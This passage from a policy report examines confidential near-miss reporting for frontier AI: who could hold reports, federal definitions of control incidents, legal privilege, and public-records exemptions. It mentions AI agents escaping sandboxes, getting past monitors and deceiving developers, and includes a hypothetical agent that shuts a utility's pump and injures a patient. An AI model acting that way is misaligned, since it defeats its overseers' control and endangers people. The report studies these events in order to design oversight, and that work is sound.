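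NIST also belongs to the Commerce Department. If the June bill passed, the same department would fine developers and house the agency that had promised them confidentiality. Congress could guard against this conflict by giving the near-miss file its own legal status, which department officials could not override.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information. An engineer at one of these companies can immediately understand a sandbox failure at another, without a regulator hearing about it. The Forum could be the fastest channel for problems that only a few developers have.

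The people who understand a report best are the sender's competitors, though, so the sender may leave out anything those competitors could use. Members might also agree, in good faith, that an embarrassing problem was less serious than it looked. The Forum can't require members to report or fix anything.

A members' scheme also leaves out much of the industry. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would hold the logs of such an attack, and the first person to notice a failed attempt might work for a hospital or a school. ASRS accepts reports from anyone with an interest in aviation, and an AI custodian would have to be similarly open.

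Companies find it easier to share other people's problems than their own. In July the White House said it would launch a group in which AI developers and essential services share the software vulnerabilities that advanced AI finds (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). A developer can tell a bank about a flaw in the bank's software without admitting any mistake of its own. A near-miss report describes the sender's own mistakes, so the group's success wouldn't prove that companies will share near-misses.

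#### An independent non-profit

METR and Redwood Research did some of a custodian's work when they examined OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI limited the period they could examine. A custodian that relies on voluntary reports always has this problem, because companies control what it sees.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and research organisations instead of hiring established incident response firms. The critics have a point about capacity, since many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer, more than a small organisation could investigate. But an incident response firm normally works for the company that hires it, and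 a custodian of near-miss reports must also serve everyone else.

Funding and legal protection are the harder problems. Outsiders will doubt a custodian funded by developers, but without that funding it would need grants, which may run out. A court could also order a private custodian to hand over its files. Congress addressed this in medicine by protecting reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations, including private ones, and could do the same for AI.

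#### Combining them

The options in the table can be combined, because one organisation can own the reports while another analyses them. NASA is legally responsible for ASRS but pays a contractor to process the reports. For AI, a non-regulatory agency could own the reports under a protective statute and hire a technical organisation to read the logs and phone the engineers. The agency would provide the legal protection and steady funding that a non-profit lacks, and the contractor could recruit specialists more easily than a government office can.

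The cost would be manageable. At the top of the narrow estimate, the custodian would receive 600 voluntary reports a year and need 15 analysts. At $200,000 each, their wages would total $3 million a year, about what NASA pays to process reports for each of its two schemes. AI specialists may well cost twice that, but $6 million would still be a small sum for the companies or the government.

The contractor would probably need AI to help with the logs. CyberScoop reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers monitor their test environments almost entirely with other AI systems, because people can't read that much data. One public commenter on ASRS suggested using language models to summarise reports. Another warned that automated processing would do harm unless it guaranteed that nobody could trace the reporter. A custodian of AI incident reports would have to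 be especially careful, because the model reading a confidential report might come from the company the report is about, or from its main competitor. Running an open-weight model on the custodian's own computers would avoid sending the report to either.

This combination would be my preference over a members' forum or a unit inside the regulator, but it depends on legislation that doesn't exist.

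### The federal process so far

In September the White House's AI framework included no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A month later NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

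The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event does not qualify if its primary cause is actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

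The federal definition draws the line between near-miss and incident earlier than a two-tier regime does. Hoefer argues that the 20 visa applications look like a control incident under the federal definition, although a two-tier regime would treat them as a near-miss. An agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox may count as a near-miss under the federal definition. Any custodian that pools reports from both systems will have to re-sort them, or its totals will mix escapes with failed attempts.

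Hoefer describes channels for sharing both kinds of event with all three agencies. NIST writes standards, CISA helps defend infrastructure, and the NSA gathers intelligence, so a developer might trust one of them and not another. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

Meanwhile, the White House is designing its own incident-reporting process. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. If the period began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of the process developers will use to flag incidents.

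The task force's tone has been closer to a regulator's than to NASA's. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It also has one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force could keep the two kinds of work separate, but a developer would want a written commitment to that before sending candid reports.

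On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose attacks without fearing legal consequences. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, did not report any adopted rule, new legal protection or date for another meeting.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, but it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, it probably would not cover an engineer's account of why her team ignored a warning.

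### Whether separation hides danger

Suppose a custodian receives five reports in a month about agents at one developer getting past the same monitor. The regulator has the power to investigate, but it doesn't know which developer is involved. If the next agent cuts off a hospital's water, a victim's family will reasonably ask why a public body had the warnings and withheld the company's name.

For years, pilots used a voluntary programme to report close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The reports didn't prevent a collision there in January 2025 between an army helicopter and an airliner, which killed all 67 people on board. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk.

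But the regulator had its own warnings. In the three years before the collision, the FAA's monitoring flagged 874 events at the airport for review, and its staff identified none of them as a near mid-air collision risk. Confidentiality can't explain why the FAA missed the danger in its own data. The regulator needed to know the route and the runway, and a custodian can pass those on without naming a pilot.

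The usual reply to the objection is that without confidentiality the regulator would get far fewer reports, not the same reports with names attached. NASA predicts a significant loss of safety data if reporters lose their protections. NASA has an interest in saying so, but the FAA gave up its own programme for much the same reason.

The reply is weaker for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots use the same runway, but a flaw in one developer's monitoring software may exist only at that developer, so describing the hazard can identify the company. There are so few frontier developers that even a vague alert may identify the one involved. The custodian can still protect the engineer who reported the flaw. It should warn every user if the flaw is in a shared tool. If only one company has the flaw, the custodian should warn that company first, set a deadline for a fix, and escalate to the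 regulator if the danger is serious.

A custodian also needs a way to make people respond. The NTSB can't order the FAA to change anything, but the law requires the Transportation Department to answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days. GovAI recommends something similar for AI developers, who would have to plan fixes for failures and have someone check that they made them. If an AI custodian could demand a written answer to each alert, a regulator that didn't act on five warnings about the same monitor would at least have to record its reasons.

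## Keeping the two files apart: protection, escalation and overlap

A company could use a confidential file to hide records that a regulator or an injured person could otherwise have seen. A lawyer could also later read out in court what an engineer told the custodian about her team's mistakes. Stronger protection for the file reduces the second risk but increases the first, so a legislature has to address both in the same statute.

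### Use limitations and safe harbours

A use limitation restricts what authorities can do with a report. A safe harbour reduces or removes the penalty for the event itself if the company reported it promptly and honestly.

Suppose an engineer tells the custodian that her team switched off an agent's monitoring on the night the agent escaped. Under a use limitation, the regulator can't fine the company based on her report, but it can if it discovers from the company's logs that monitoring was off. Under a safe harbour, the regulator can use any evidence it has, but it must reduce the fine because the company came forward.

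The public loses less under the use limitation, since the regulator is no worse off than if nobody had reported. But the limitation is hard to enforce once the regulator has read the report, because an investigator who knows about the monitoring gap also knows which log to ask for. This is another reason to give the reports to a separate custodian.

GovAI recommends a pilot of safe harbours, which makes sense because nobody knows how much leniency AI companies would need. The pilot would have to set exact terms. For example, a state could halve the fine for a company that reports within 72 hours, and restore the full amount if the company left out something it knew. But California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the company would save at most $500,000 per violation. Companies probably worry more about lawsuits from injured people, and protection from those would come at the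 victims' expense.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which developers would report safety information, including near-misses, to governments, other participating developers and outside experts. According to IAPS's summary of the paper, a regulatory version would protect companies from liability "arising from participation" in the system. This could mean only that sending a report creates no new liability, or it could also shield the company from liability for the event it reported. The broader protection is much harder to defend, because a report does not help a patient whom an agent has injured. The proposal also includes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

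It also includes incentives other than leniency. Developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues would also share information only with developers that contribute some. That might work for research on safeguards, but it is a bad rule for urgent warnings, because a developer that never reports anything still needs to know about a flaw in a widely used sandbox.

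Whatever its form, such protection usually excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations.

### Protecting the engineer and protecting the company

Aviation reporting programs protect the individual who reports, which makes sense because the regulator can suspend a pilot's licence. The state AI laws fine developers, not their engineers, so leniency from the regulator would do little for an engineer. She is more likely to worry about losing her job, while her employer worries about fines and lawsuits.

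Protecting only the engineer or only the company would not work well. If the law protected only the engineer, a court could use her report against the company, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to stop staff from writing to the custodian. If it protected only the company, the company could work out who had written the report and dismiss her. One exception in US medical law allows the release of a confidential report only if every health care provider it identifies agrees. An AI law could likewise require consent from both the company and the reporter before a report is released.

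The company's conduct should affect its own protection but not the engineer's. If she reports an escape that her managers decided to keep quiet, her report should stay confidential, and the company should still face the full penalty for any reporting duty it broke.

### How hospitals used their safety files

Congress took up part of the Institute of Medicine's proposal in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the Act, a hospital can collect information about errors in an internal safety system and send it to a patient safety organisation, an approved body that pools reports from many hospitals and gives advice. Material the hospital prepares for this purpose and sends there is privileged, so, with narrow exceptions, courts can't order its release and nobody can use it as evidence. In 2014, a person who knowingly or recklessly disclosed identifiable material faced a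 fine of up to $11,000.

The Act does not protect medical records or information that exists separately from the safety system, and it leaves state reporting duties in place. By November 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had their own systems for reporting harmful events, according to *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services. The confidential federal tier therefore existed alongside mandatory state ones, and problems arose over documents that belonged to both.

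The Kentucky Supreme Court's *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) concerned Luvetta Goff, who died after complications in elective spine surgery in January 2011. A nurse entered a report in the hospital's safety system the same day. Kentucky required hospitals to keep incident reports, but this hospital created all of them in that system, which automatically sent them to the safety organisation every 45 days. When Goff's estate asked for the nurse's report, her surgeons argued that it was privileged.

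The lead opinion disagreed. If the state required the hospital to collect the information, the hospital could not make it privileged by storing it only in the safety system. The trial judge would have to read the report privately and separate what the state required from the rest. Two dissenting judges agreed that the estate was entitled to the information but wanted the hospital to supply it from a separate record. They feared that hospitals would stop taking part if judges could search their safety files.

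An Illinois court had ruled the other way in 2012 on medication error reports from the pharmacy chain Walgreen. The Kentucky Supreme Court pointed out that Illinois did not require pharmacies to file such reports. So the privilege can depend more on whether another law required a document than on what the document contains.

The conflict was sharper in Florida, where more than 80% of voters in 2004 had approved a constitutional right for patients to see records of any "adverse medical incident". The right covered near-misses as well as injuries, because it included acts that *could have* injured someone. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, her brother sued the hospital and asked for records of earlier incidents as well as her own. The hospital handed over the reports it had to file with the state and two internal reports about her, but withheld others as privileged.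 The Florida Supreme Court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017) that the hospital could not shield records by choosing where to file them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

Doctors had warned that such a ruling could discourage hospitals from sharing information, as the American Medical Association (AMA) explains in *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case*. The AMA had a fair point about near-misses, since Florida gave patients access to the same reports that the federal scheme was meant to encourage. But the hospital's position would have let each hospital decide what an injured patient could see.

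Some hospitals had been abusing the privilege. HHS described hospitals that kept legally required records only in the safety system and then refused to release them. Others appeared to have made the required record elsewhere, copied it into the safety system, destroyed the original and claimed that the copy was privileged. Under the guidance, a record that the law requires is not privileged, no matter where the hospital keeps it, and a copy loses its privilege if the original disappears while the hospital still has a duty to keep it. HHS told hospitals to maintain at least two separate systems or spaces. It also told regulators not to demand privileged material and to work with hospitals where the regulators' requirements were vague.

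The Kentucky Supreme Court reached a compromise in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Hon William G. Clouse Jr* (2016). If a hospital can prove that it met its state reporting duties, the trial judge has no reason to look in its safety file. If it can't, the judge may read the file privately and release whatever a state report would normally contain. An AI law should copy this rule because it would give companies a strong reason to file their mandatory reports properly.

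### Protect the analysis, leave the facts open

A more recent Kentucky case separated an incident report that had to be released from an analysis that stayed privileged. In May 2022 a patient at a hospital in Paducah fell and broke her hip. Her illness had left her confused, and she could not remember the fall. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page analysis of the causes. In *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court ordered the release of the incident report because state rules required the hospital to track such events. It kept the whole analysis privileged, including the passages that only described the fall. The patient could still seek the facts through other documents, written questions and interviews under oath.

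An AI law should therefore protect the analysis but not the underlying facts. The privilege should cover what someone writes for the custodian and the custodian's own work on it, but not logs, instructions to the agent, system settings or emails that would have existed anyway. If an engineer attaches a log to her report, the custodian keeps its copy confidential, but a court can still order the company to produce the original.

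This works only if the facts are also recorded somewhere else. The Paducah patient's medical record did not say where or how she fell, so without the incident report she would have depended largely on what the staff remembered. AI agents usually leave logs, but companies don't keep them forever. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the AI Act's minimum retention period of six months may expire before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. Once a near-miss report is filed, the company should therefore have to keep the related logs for longer, perhaps for the five years that the EU's Code requires for incident records.

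An AI law that required companies to send certain near-misses to a custodian would have to state that the privilege covers these reports even though they are compulsory. In medicine, the privilege does not cover records that a state requires a hospital to make. If the AI law copied that wording, the compulsory near-miss reports could lose their confidentiality.

### A near-miss that turns out to have injured someone

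Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a frontier developer's test agent enters a real water utility's control panel and shuts down a pump for 40 minutes. The utility knows of no injuries, so an engineer files a near-miss report with the custodian that day (day 0). On Saturday 13 March (day 12), the utility tells the developer that the loss of water interrupted a patient's dialysis and injured him.

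The event now appears to be a critical safety incident, because the developer lost control of a model and someone suffered bodily injury. California allows 15 days from *discovering the critical safety incident*. On day 0 the developer knew about the escape but not about the injury that made the escape reportable, so the period most naturally runs from day 12 to day 27 (28 March). The state could argue that discovering the escape was enough, which would make the deadline day 15. Reporting by then would avoid the dispute.

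In New York and Illinois the developer has 72 hours. If that period also starts on day 12, it ends on day 15 (16 March). New York's period may start earlier if the law's final text includes the reasonable-belief standard the state announced. If the clinic had emailed the developer about an injured patient on day 9, the developer might have had reason to believe then that an incident had occurred, and the deadline would have been day 12. If the agent could still shut down the pump and endanger other patients, California and New York would require a report within 24 hours. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also covers incident reporting and would override some state law, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

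The developer has to make the report. The engineer's confidential account does not count as one, and the custodian should not file on the developer's behalf. If the custodian hears about the patient first, it should phone the developer that day, and the developer's reporting period would start with that call.

No AI law yet specifies what a custodian may disclose in this situation. Under a reasonable rule, the custodian could immediately warn other developers that a test agent had reached a live control panel, without naming the company. It would say nothing to the regulator while the developer still had time to report. On day 16, the custodian would ask the developer for proof that it had met the 72-hour deadline. If the developer had none, the custodian would give the regulator the company's name, the date of the event and the fact that someone may have been hurt, but not the engineer's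 name or report. If lives were in immediate danger, the custodian would contact the authorities at once.

Any exception may put some people off reporting. But the developer can avoid triggering this one by obeying the law, and the custodian can print it on the form so that people know about it before they report. Without the exception, escalation would depend entirely on the company with the most to lose from it.

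The papers in the case would have different status:

| Paper | Written | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's logs, sandbox settings, staff emails | Day 0 or earlier | No |
| Developer's routine internal incident record | Day 0 | No |
| Engineer's report to the custodian | Day 0 | Yes, even after day 12 |
| Custodian's notes of its call with her | Day 4 | Yes |
| Developer's analysis of the causes, written for the custodian | Day 10 | Yes |
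| Developer's report to the state | By day 15 | No |
| New analysis written for the regulator | After day 15 | No |

The engineer's report is the difficult one. The patient's lawyer could argue that it is the most honest account, since the engineer wrote it before anyone expected a lawsuit. But if it lost its protection on day 12, no engineer could rely on the promise of confidentiality, because nobody filing a near-miss report can rule out an undiscovered injury.

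Florida's First District Court of Appeal decided a similar case in *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (2022). A baby had trouble breathing at birth, and a hospital employee wrote a safety report 12 days later. Doctors later diagnosed cerebral palsy. The court kept the report privileged because the hospital had sent it to its safety organisation and the report did not describe an injury that state law required the hospital to report. Nobody had diagnosed a brain or spinal injury when the employee wrote it.

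That ruling is useful but not conclusive, because the judges asked the Florida Supreme Court to review the question and the case settled before that court answered. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association, argued in *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023) that state record-keeping rules did cover the report.

Medicine also has a rule for reports written but not yet sent. According to HHS, a hospital can withdraw such a document from the safety system if it records the withdrawal and its date. The document then loses its privilege, and the hospital can use it to meet a state duty. Once the safety organisation has the report, the hospital can't withdraw it, but it can write a new account from unprivileged sources, and witnesses can still describe what they saw. In the water utility case, the engineer sent her report on day 0, so the developer would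 have to prepare its state report from the logs. Keeping the files separate is worth this small amount of duplicated work.

### What California can do with a report

Under SB 53, the attorney general and Cal OES can both forward critical safety incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other parts of the state and federal government. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they can share a report despite those risks. The clause does not limit which federal departments may receive a report or what they may do with it. It also does not require the state to notify the developer or remove an employee's name before sharing.

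These provisions do not bar the state from using a report in enforcement. The attorney general, who brings cases under SB 53, is also one of the two officials who can pass the reports on. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, but that limits only what the public can obtain. SB 53 also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a developer that truthfully reports that its staff skipped a required check could be supplying evidence against itself.

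This is defensible for serious incidents, since accountability is the purpose of the mandatory tier, but it would be a serious problem for near-misses. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use have somewhat better protection, because Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need them and the sharing clause does not mention them. But SB 53 does not expressly ban using them in enforcement either. A developer that added a candid account of its near-misses to a summary would have to trust the state not to use it that way.

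California would need to amend the law before it could promise confidentiality to people who report near-misses. One short clause could read: "No authority may use a report to the custodian, or the custodian's analysis of it, as evidence against the person or company that sent it. Records that exist independently of the report remain available." A second clause would have to exclude these reports from the state's power to share them, except for the few facts the custodian may disclose when a developer misses its deadline.

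## Exempting reports from public-records laws

An engineer's confidential report to a public body could reach strangers as well as regulators, because it is usually a public record, and in the United States anyone can request it without giving a reason. After the water utility incident, a journalist might request the report to learn how the agent reached the real control panel, and a rival developer might want the same details to use against a competitor. The injured patient's lawyer might try a cheap records request before paying to litigate.

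Public-records laws let people check what officials knew and what they did about it. A regulator that ignored five warnings about one developer would have a motive to hide them. Any exemption therefore needs a justification, and one that is good enough for near-misses may not be good enough for serious incidents.

### What happens to a request

An agency that receives a request finds the record and checks whether an exemption applies. An exemption normally protects only the sensitive part of a document. Under Illinois's general rule, set out in *Public Act 0526 104th General Assembly*, an agency may black out the exempt part but must release the rest.

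Without a special exemption, a developer may have to argue for weeks to keep a report secret. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the public officers law* (2025) shows the state's current procedure alongside proposed changes. Under the current procedure, a company can ask the agency to withhold what it submits. If somebody then requests the record, the company has ten business days to explain why it should stay secret, and the agency has seven to decide. The losing side has seven to appeal, and the head of the agency has ten to rule. This can take 34 business days, almost seven weeks, before anyone goes to court, and the company has the burden of proof throughout.

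The engineer would be less protected than her employer, because the procedure mainly covers trade secrets and information that would harm a company's competitive position if released. Her account of who switched off a network rule doesn't easily fit either category. An official who promised her confidentiality in good faith might still have no legal ground for refusing the request.

### When a promise is enough

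Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a government promise of confidentiality can affect whether a record must be released. Exemption 4 of the Act covers confidential "commercial or financial information" that private parties give the government. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's sales figures from the food stamp programme. According to Justia's summary (2019), stores customarily kept these figures private, and the government had long promised retailers confidentiality to encourage them to take part.

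The Court ruled for the retailers. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It also dropped an older requirement to show that release would cause "substantial competitive harm", as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Confidential Commercial or Financial Information Is Exempt from FOIA*.

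This would help a developer that reported a near-miss to a federal custodian such as NIST, because its account of a failed test concerns its own product and would normally be kept private. An engineer's personal account or a report from a nurse who noticed an agent behaving oddly fits less easily, because neither is obviously commercial. A developer that has already published part of the story, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, can't call that part confidential.

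The words "at least where" also leave open what happens when the agency gave no assurance of confidentiality. A custodian should therefore print the assurance on its form. But a new agency head could stop giving it, and people deciding whether to report next year will consider that possibility.

### Exemption by separate statute

Congress wrote a clearer exemption into the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The U.S. Code exempts reports under this law from FOIA and from every state, tribal and local records law. A company may also designate its report as commercial, financial and proprietary, but the exemption applies either way. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can still issue warnings based on the reports. It must anonymise the victim before sharing the information with infrastructure operators or the public, according to FindLaw's *Information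 shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. An AI custodian needs much the same combination of a records exemption and permission to issue anonymised warnings.

CIRCIA's reporting duty has not started. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was pending on 10 November. Once the rule takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

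Companies that report voluntarily can use an older protection in the U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024). If the company attaches a specified statement, the information and the company's identity are exempt from FOIA. A state that receives the information from the federal government can't release it under its own records law or pass it on without the company's written consent. The state can use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate and prosecute crimes.

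A developer could probably use this route to report that its agent reached a water utility's controls, but probably not to report that its agent nearly spent $200,000 of a user's money, because that has little to do with infrastructure. The protection also covers only *voluntary* submissions, so a law that made some near-miss reports compulsory would need its own exemption.

### The three state AI laws

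SB 53's exemption is categorical and never expires. Cal OES doesn't have to show that releasing a report would harm anyone. In the text published by CounselStack, the exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports.

The exemption's wording still has gaps. When lives are in imminent danger, a developer may warn the police instead of Cal OES, but the exemption covers only incident reports that go to Cal OES. A police department would need another reason to withhold the warning. The exemption also doesn't mention letters about a report. If OpenAI and Cal OES corresponded about the Hugging Face breach, a journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because Cal OES said the breach didn't meet the threshold.

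Cal OES may also forward a report to the federal government, where California's exemption doesn't apply. A federal agency would follow FOIA, and the developer would have to argue that Exemption 4 covers the report. The California clause also allows Cal OES to withhold a report but doesn't require it to. That discretion may be useful for serious incidents, but a person reporting a near-miss would want the law to prohibit release.

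The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, partly fixes the forwarding problem. It keeps a report exempt from the state's records law when the new office passes it to another government body, but New York can't bind federal agencies. The bill also confirms that the 72-hour period can start when a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

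New York's clause seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts assessments of risk from internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to submit summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. California's exemption matches its version of the duty, so the mistake may have arisen when New York moved the duty to a different section. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature intended, since the bill also provides a confidential way for developers to submit the summaries. But a requester could still make the developer and the state argue that the exemption applies.

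The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts five kinds of record. Three are the same as California's. The other two are unredacted reports of the independent audits that large developers must commission from 2028, and the auditors' notes and working papers. The drafters could have given officials' own notes on incident reports the same protection, but they did not.

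Illinois also requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It would make sense to treat reports of serious incidents the same way, but none of the three states does.

### The EU's balancing test

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they learn under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. Article 55 applies this duty to the information that providers of general-purpose models submit, so the duty covers their serious incident reports. A separate law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens and residents request documents from the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a journalist in Paris could ask it for OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach.

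The Commission would have to refuse access to a report if releasing it would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favoured disclosure. It must release any part that no exception covers. Each exception lasts only as long as the content justifies it, normally for no more than 30 years, although the exception for commercial interests can last longer.

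The AI Office has a good reason to refuse the journalist's request while it is still questioning OpenAI, but that reason weakens once the case closes. OpenAI could then rely on Article 78, and the journalist could reply that the fact of an agent's break-in is not a trade secret, even if the method is. The EU's access regulation covers only the EU's own institutions, so access to a report filed with a national authority depends on that country's law.

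Reports can also leave the EU. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A US agency that received a report this way would have to process requests for it under FOIA.

| Law | When officials can withhold a report | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
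| California, SB 53 | It is one of three listed kinds | None | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | It is one of two listed kinds, or the office passed it to another public body | None | In force from the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | It is one of five listed kinds | None | In force from the start of 2027 |
| FOIA, Exemption 4 | It is commercial or financial, and the owner kept it private and shared it under a promise | None fixed | In force |
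| CIRCIA | It is a report under that law | None | Reporting duty awaits the final rule |
| EU, Regulation 1049/2001 | Release would undermine a protected interest, which a public interest can sometimes outweigh | As long as justified, normally 30 years at most | In force |

### California protects the wrong tier

The Institute of Medicine wanted reports of serious harm to become public after an investigation and near-miss reports to stay confidential. SB 53 does nearly the opposite. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, so its public-records exemption mostly covers reports of events that killed or injured someone. An engineer's near-miss report to Cal OES probably wouldn't qualify, because it isn't a report of a critical safety incident. Cal OES would need another exemption to withhold it.

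Part of the secrecy came from late bargaining. In July 2025 the bill required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That version also counted the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The committee's September analysis listed both points among the changes made in response to opponents. Developers would instead send Cal OES confidential summaries, and some kinds of incident would count only if they caused harm. The state therefore receives fewer reports than the July bill would have required, and the public can see less of what the state receives.

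Secrecy suits some reports better than others. A report that a model deceived its developer, for example, may involve no harm but a lot of sensitive detail. The exemption covers only the report, so a victim can still talk to the press about what happened. Cal OES must also publish anonymised totals each year. But the family of a patient who died could not use a records request to find out what the developer had told the state.

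### Testing the case for secrecy

Trade secrets are a weak reason to exempt a whole report of a serious incident. A competent lawyer can write the short statement that SB 53 requires without revealing how the model works. The law already uses a narrower protection for published safety frameworks. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It's odd that the law doesn't treat incident reports the same way and instead exempts them entirely, even when someone has died.

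Security details are a better reason for an exemption. If a report explains how an agent escaped from a sandbox that ten companies use, publishing it could help attackers or lead other agents to try the same escape. But this danger usually passes once all the companies have fixed the sandbox.

Candour matters much less for serious incidents than for near-misses, because the law compels developers to report serious incidents and they can face penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Publicity could still make reports vaguer, because a developer that expects newspapers to quote its report will write the shortest statement the law allows, and SB 53 allows a very short one. Requiring more detail is a better remedy than exempting the reports from public-records laws.

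The best argument for SB 53's exemption is that early reports can be wrong. For example, a developer might attribute an injury to an AI agent when a faulty valve caused it. If every report became public immediately, developers would delay reporting until they were sure of the cause. This justifies keeping a report secret during the investigation, which might last months, but it doesn't justify keeping it secret permanently.

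Public scrutiny can also improve an investigation. Arnold and Llerena observe that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, raised important questions about the Hugging Face breach within days. They could because both companies had published accounts of it. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, in an exempt report, the experts would have had no account to examine.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for near-misses, because the reports depend on engineers being candid. The public also loses less, since nobody was hurt and the custodian can publish the lessons without names. The main danger is that secrecy also hides a regulator's failure to act, so an exemption for near-miss reports shouldn't cover the custodian's alerts to the regulator or the regulator's replies, once identifying details are removed.

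### Exemptions that end

New York came close to limiting permanent secrecy for business records in general. Under the Assembly bill, a company would have had to specify which parts of a record it wanted withheld, for no more than three years at a time. The protection would have lapsed unless the company applied for another three years at least 60 days before the period ended. In Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support A1410 (Rosenthal L) / S9777 (Sepúlveda)* (2026), a group of transparency organisations argued that companies should not be able to keep records from the public permanently. The group was mostly concerned with what the state pays its contractors.

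The Assembly passed the bill, but BillTrack50 lists it as dead since 5 June 2026. It wouldn't have affected the RAISE Act, because it covered exceptions that companies request, not exemptions that the legislature grants to a whole class of reports. The bill's method would still work well for serious AI incidents.

Suppose the developer in the water utility case sends its state report on 16 March 2027. The company's name, the date and the fact of the injury could become available when the investigation ends, or after a year if it is still open. The description of the weakness in the test setup could stay exempt until 16 March 2030. If the weakness were still dangerous, the developer could apply for an extension by 15 January 2030. The patient's name would stay exempt unless he agreed to release it.

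New York might be able to do some of this without a new statute. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the Department of Financial Services may consider additional publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The department could require developers to publish a redacted account of each serious incident while keeping the original report exempt.

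An expiry date would do more damage to near-miss reporting. Three years later, the engineer may still work for the same company or want a job at its rival, so her identity needs protection without a time limit. It is safest to delete her name early, as NASA does, because the custodian cannot release a name it no longer has. But there are so few frontier developers that the events described may identify the company, so the custodian would also need an exemption for the full text.

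### Exemption and subpoena

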